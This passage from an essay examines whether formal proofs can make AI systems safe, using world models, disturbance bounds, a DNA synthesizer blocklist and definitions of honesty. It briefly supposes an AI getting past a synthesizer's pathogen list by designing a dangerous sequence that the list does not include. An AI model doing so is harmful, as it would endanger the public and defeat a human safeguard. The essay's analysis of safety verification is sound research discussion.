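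Supporters can reply that a world model needs to be conservative rather than accurate. Nobody has to predict when people will open the window if the proof covers every disturbance between −2 and 2. If a sensor detects a larger one, the system can switch to a simpler backup. Engineers already build bridges and aircraft with such safety margins, and a proof can make the reasoning from those margins to the conclusion much more reliable.

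This answer works well for rooms and probably for aircraft, but less well when the disturbance is a person. A cautious model of how people respond to a chatbot would have to allow that someone might do almost anything after reading a message, so only a system that sends no messages could be proved harmless under that model.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether dangerous AI would have to act through a few channels that people can describe exactly. A DNA synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA to order, is a plausible example. Engineers could prove that its software never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens, without modelling the AI that places the order. But an AI might design a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, and biologists would have to judge whether it is dangerous. Proofs would make this kind of attack harder but wouldn't rule it out, which is useful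 but less than Tegmark and Omohundro hope for.

### Which gaps AI can fill

The gaps differ a great deal in what it would take to close them:

| What is missing | What would supply it |
|---|---|
| Theorems on when solutions exist and how long they last | Formalizing known mathematics |
| More network layers and floating-point operations | Formalizing published definitions, then testing them against real hardware |
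| Good bounds for large networks | Better algorithms and more computing |
| The size of disturbances, delays and sensor errors | Measurement |
| A way to tell what a model believes | Experiments, and a clearer idea of what belief is in a machine |
| A definition of harm | Agreement on baselines and acceptable risk |

AI could probably fill the first gap now. The proof of Peano's 19th-century theorem is in many textbooks, and AI agents have formalized far larger bodies of theory in days. Lean's contributors have given dynamical systems less attention than algebra, so the omissions reflect their interests more than the difficulty of the subject. The same is true of computer science, where *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) calls the knowledge available in Lean "quite limited".

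Definitions will need more human attention than proofs. Krippendorf and colleagues find that AI is worse at choosing definitions than at writing proofs, because Lean cannot detect when a definition is wrong. They suggest using AI to write tests that a wrong definition would fail, which would at least make a reviewer's job easier.

People could test definitions of honesty in a similar way before trying to prove anything with them. They could collect a few hundred cases, such as a sincere mistake, a true but misleading report, a line in a play and a polite evasion, and record which ones most people consider dishonest. A proposed definition would have to classify the cases roughly as those people did. The simple definition above would fail on the misleading report, and people could discover this without using Lean.
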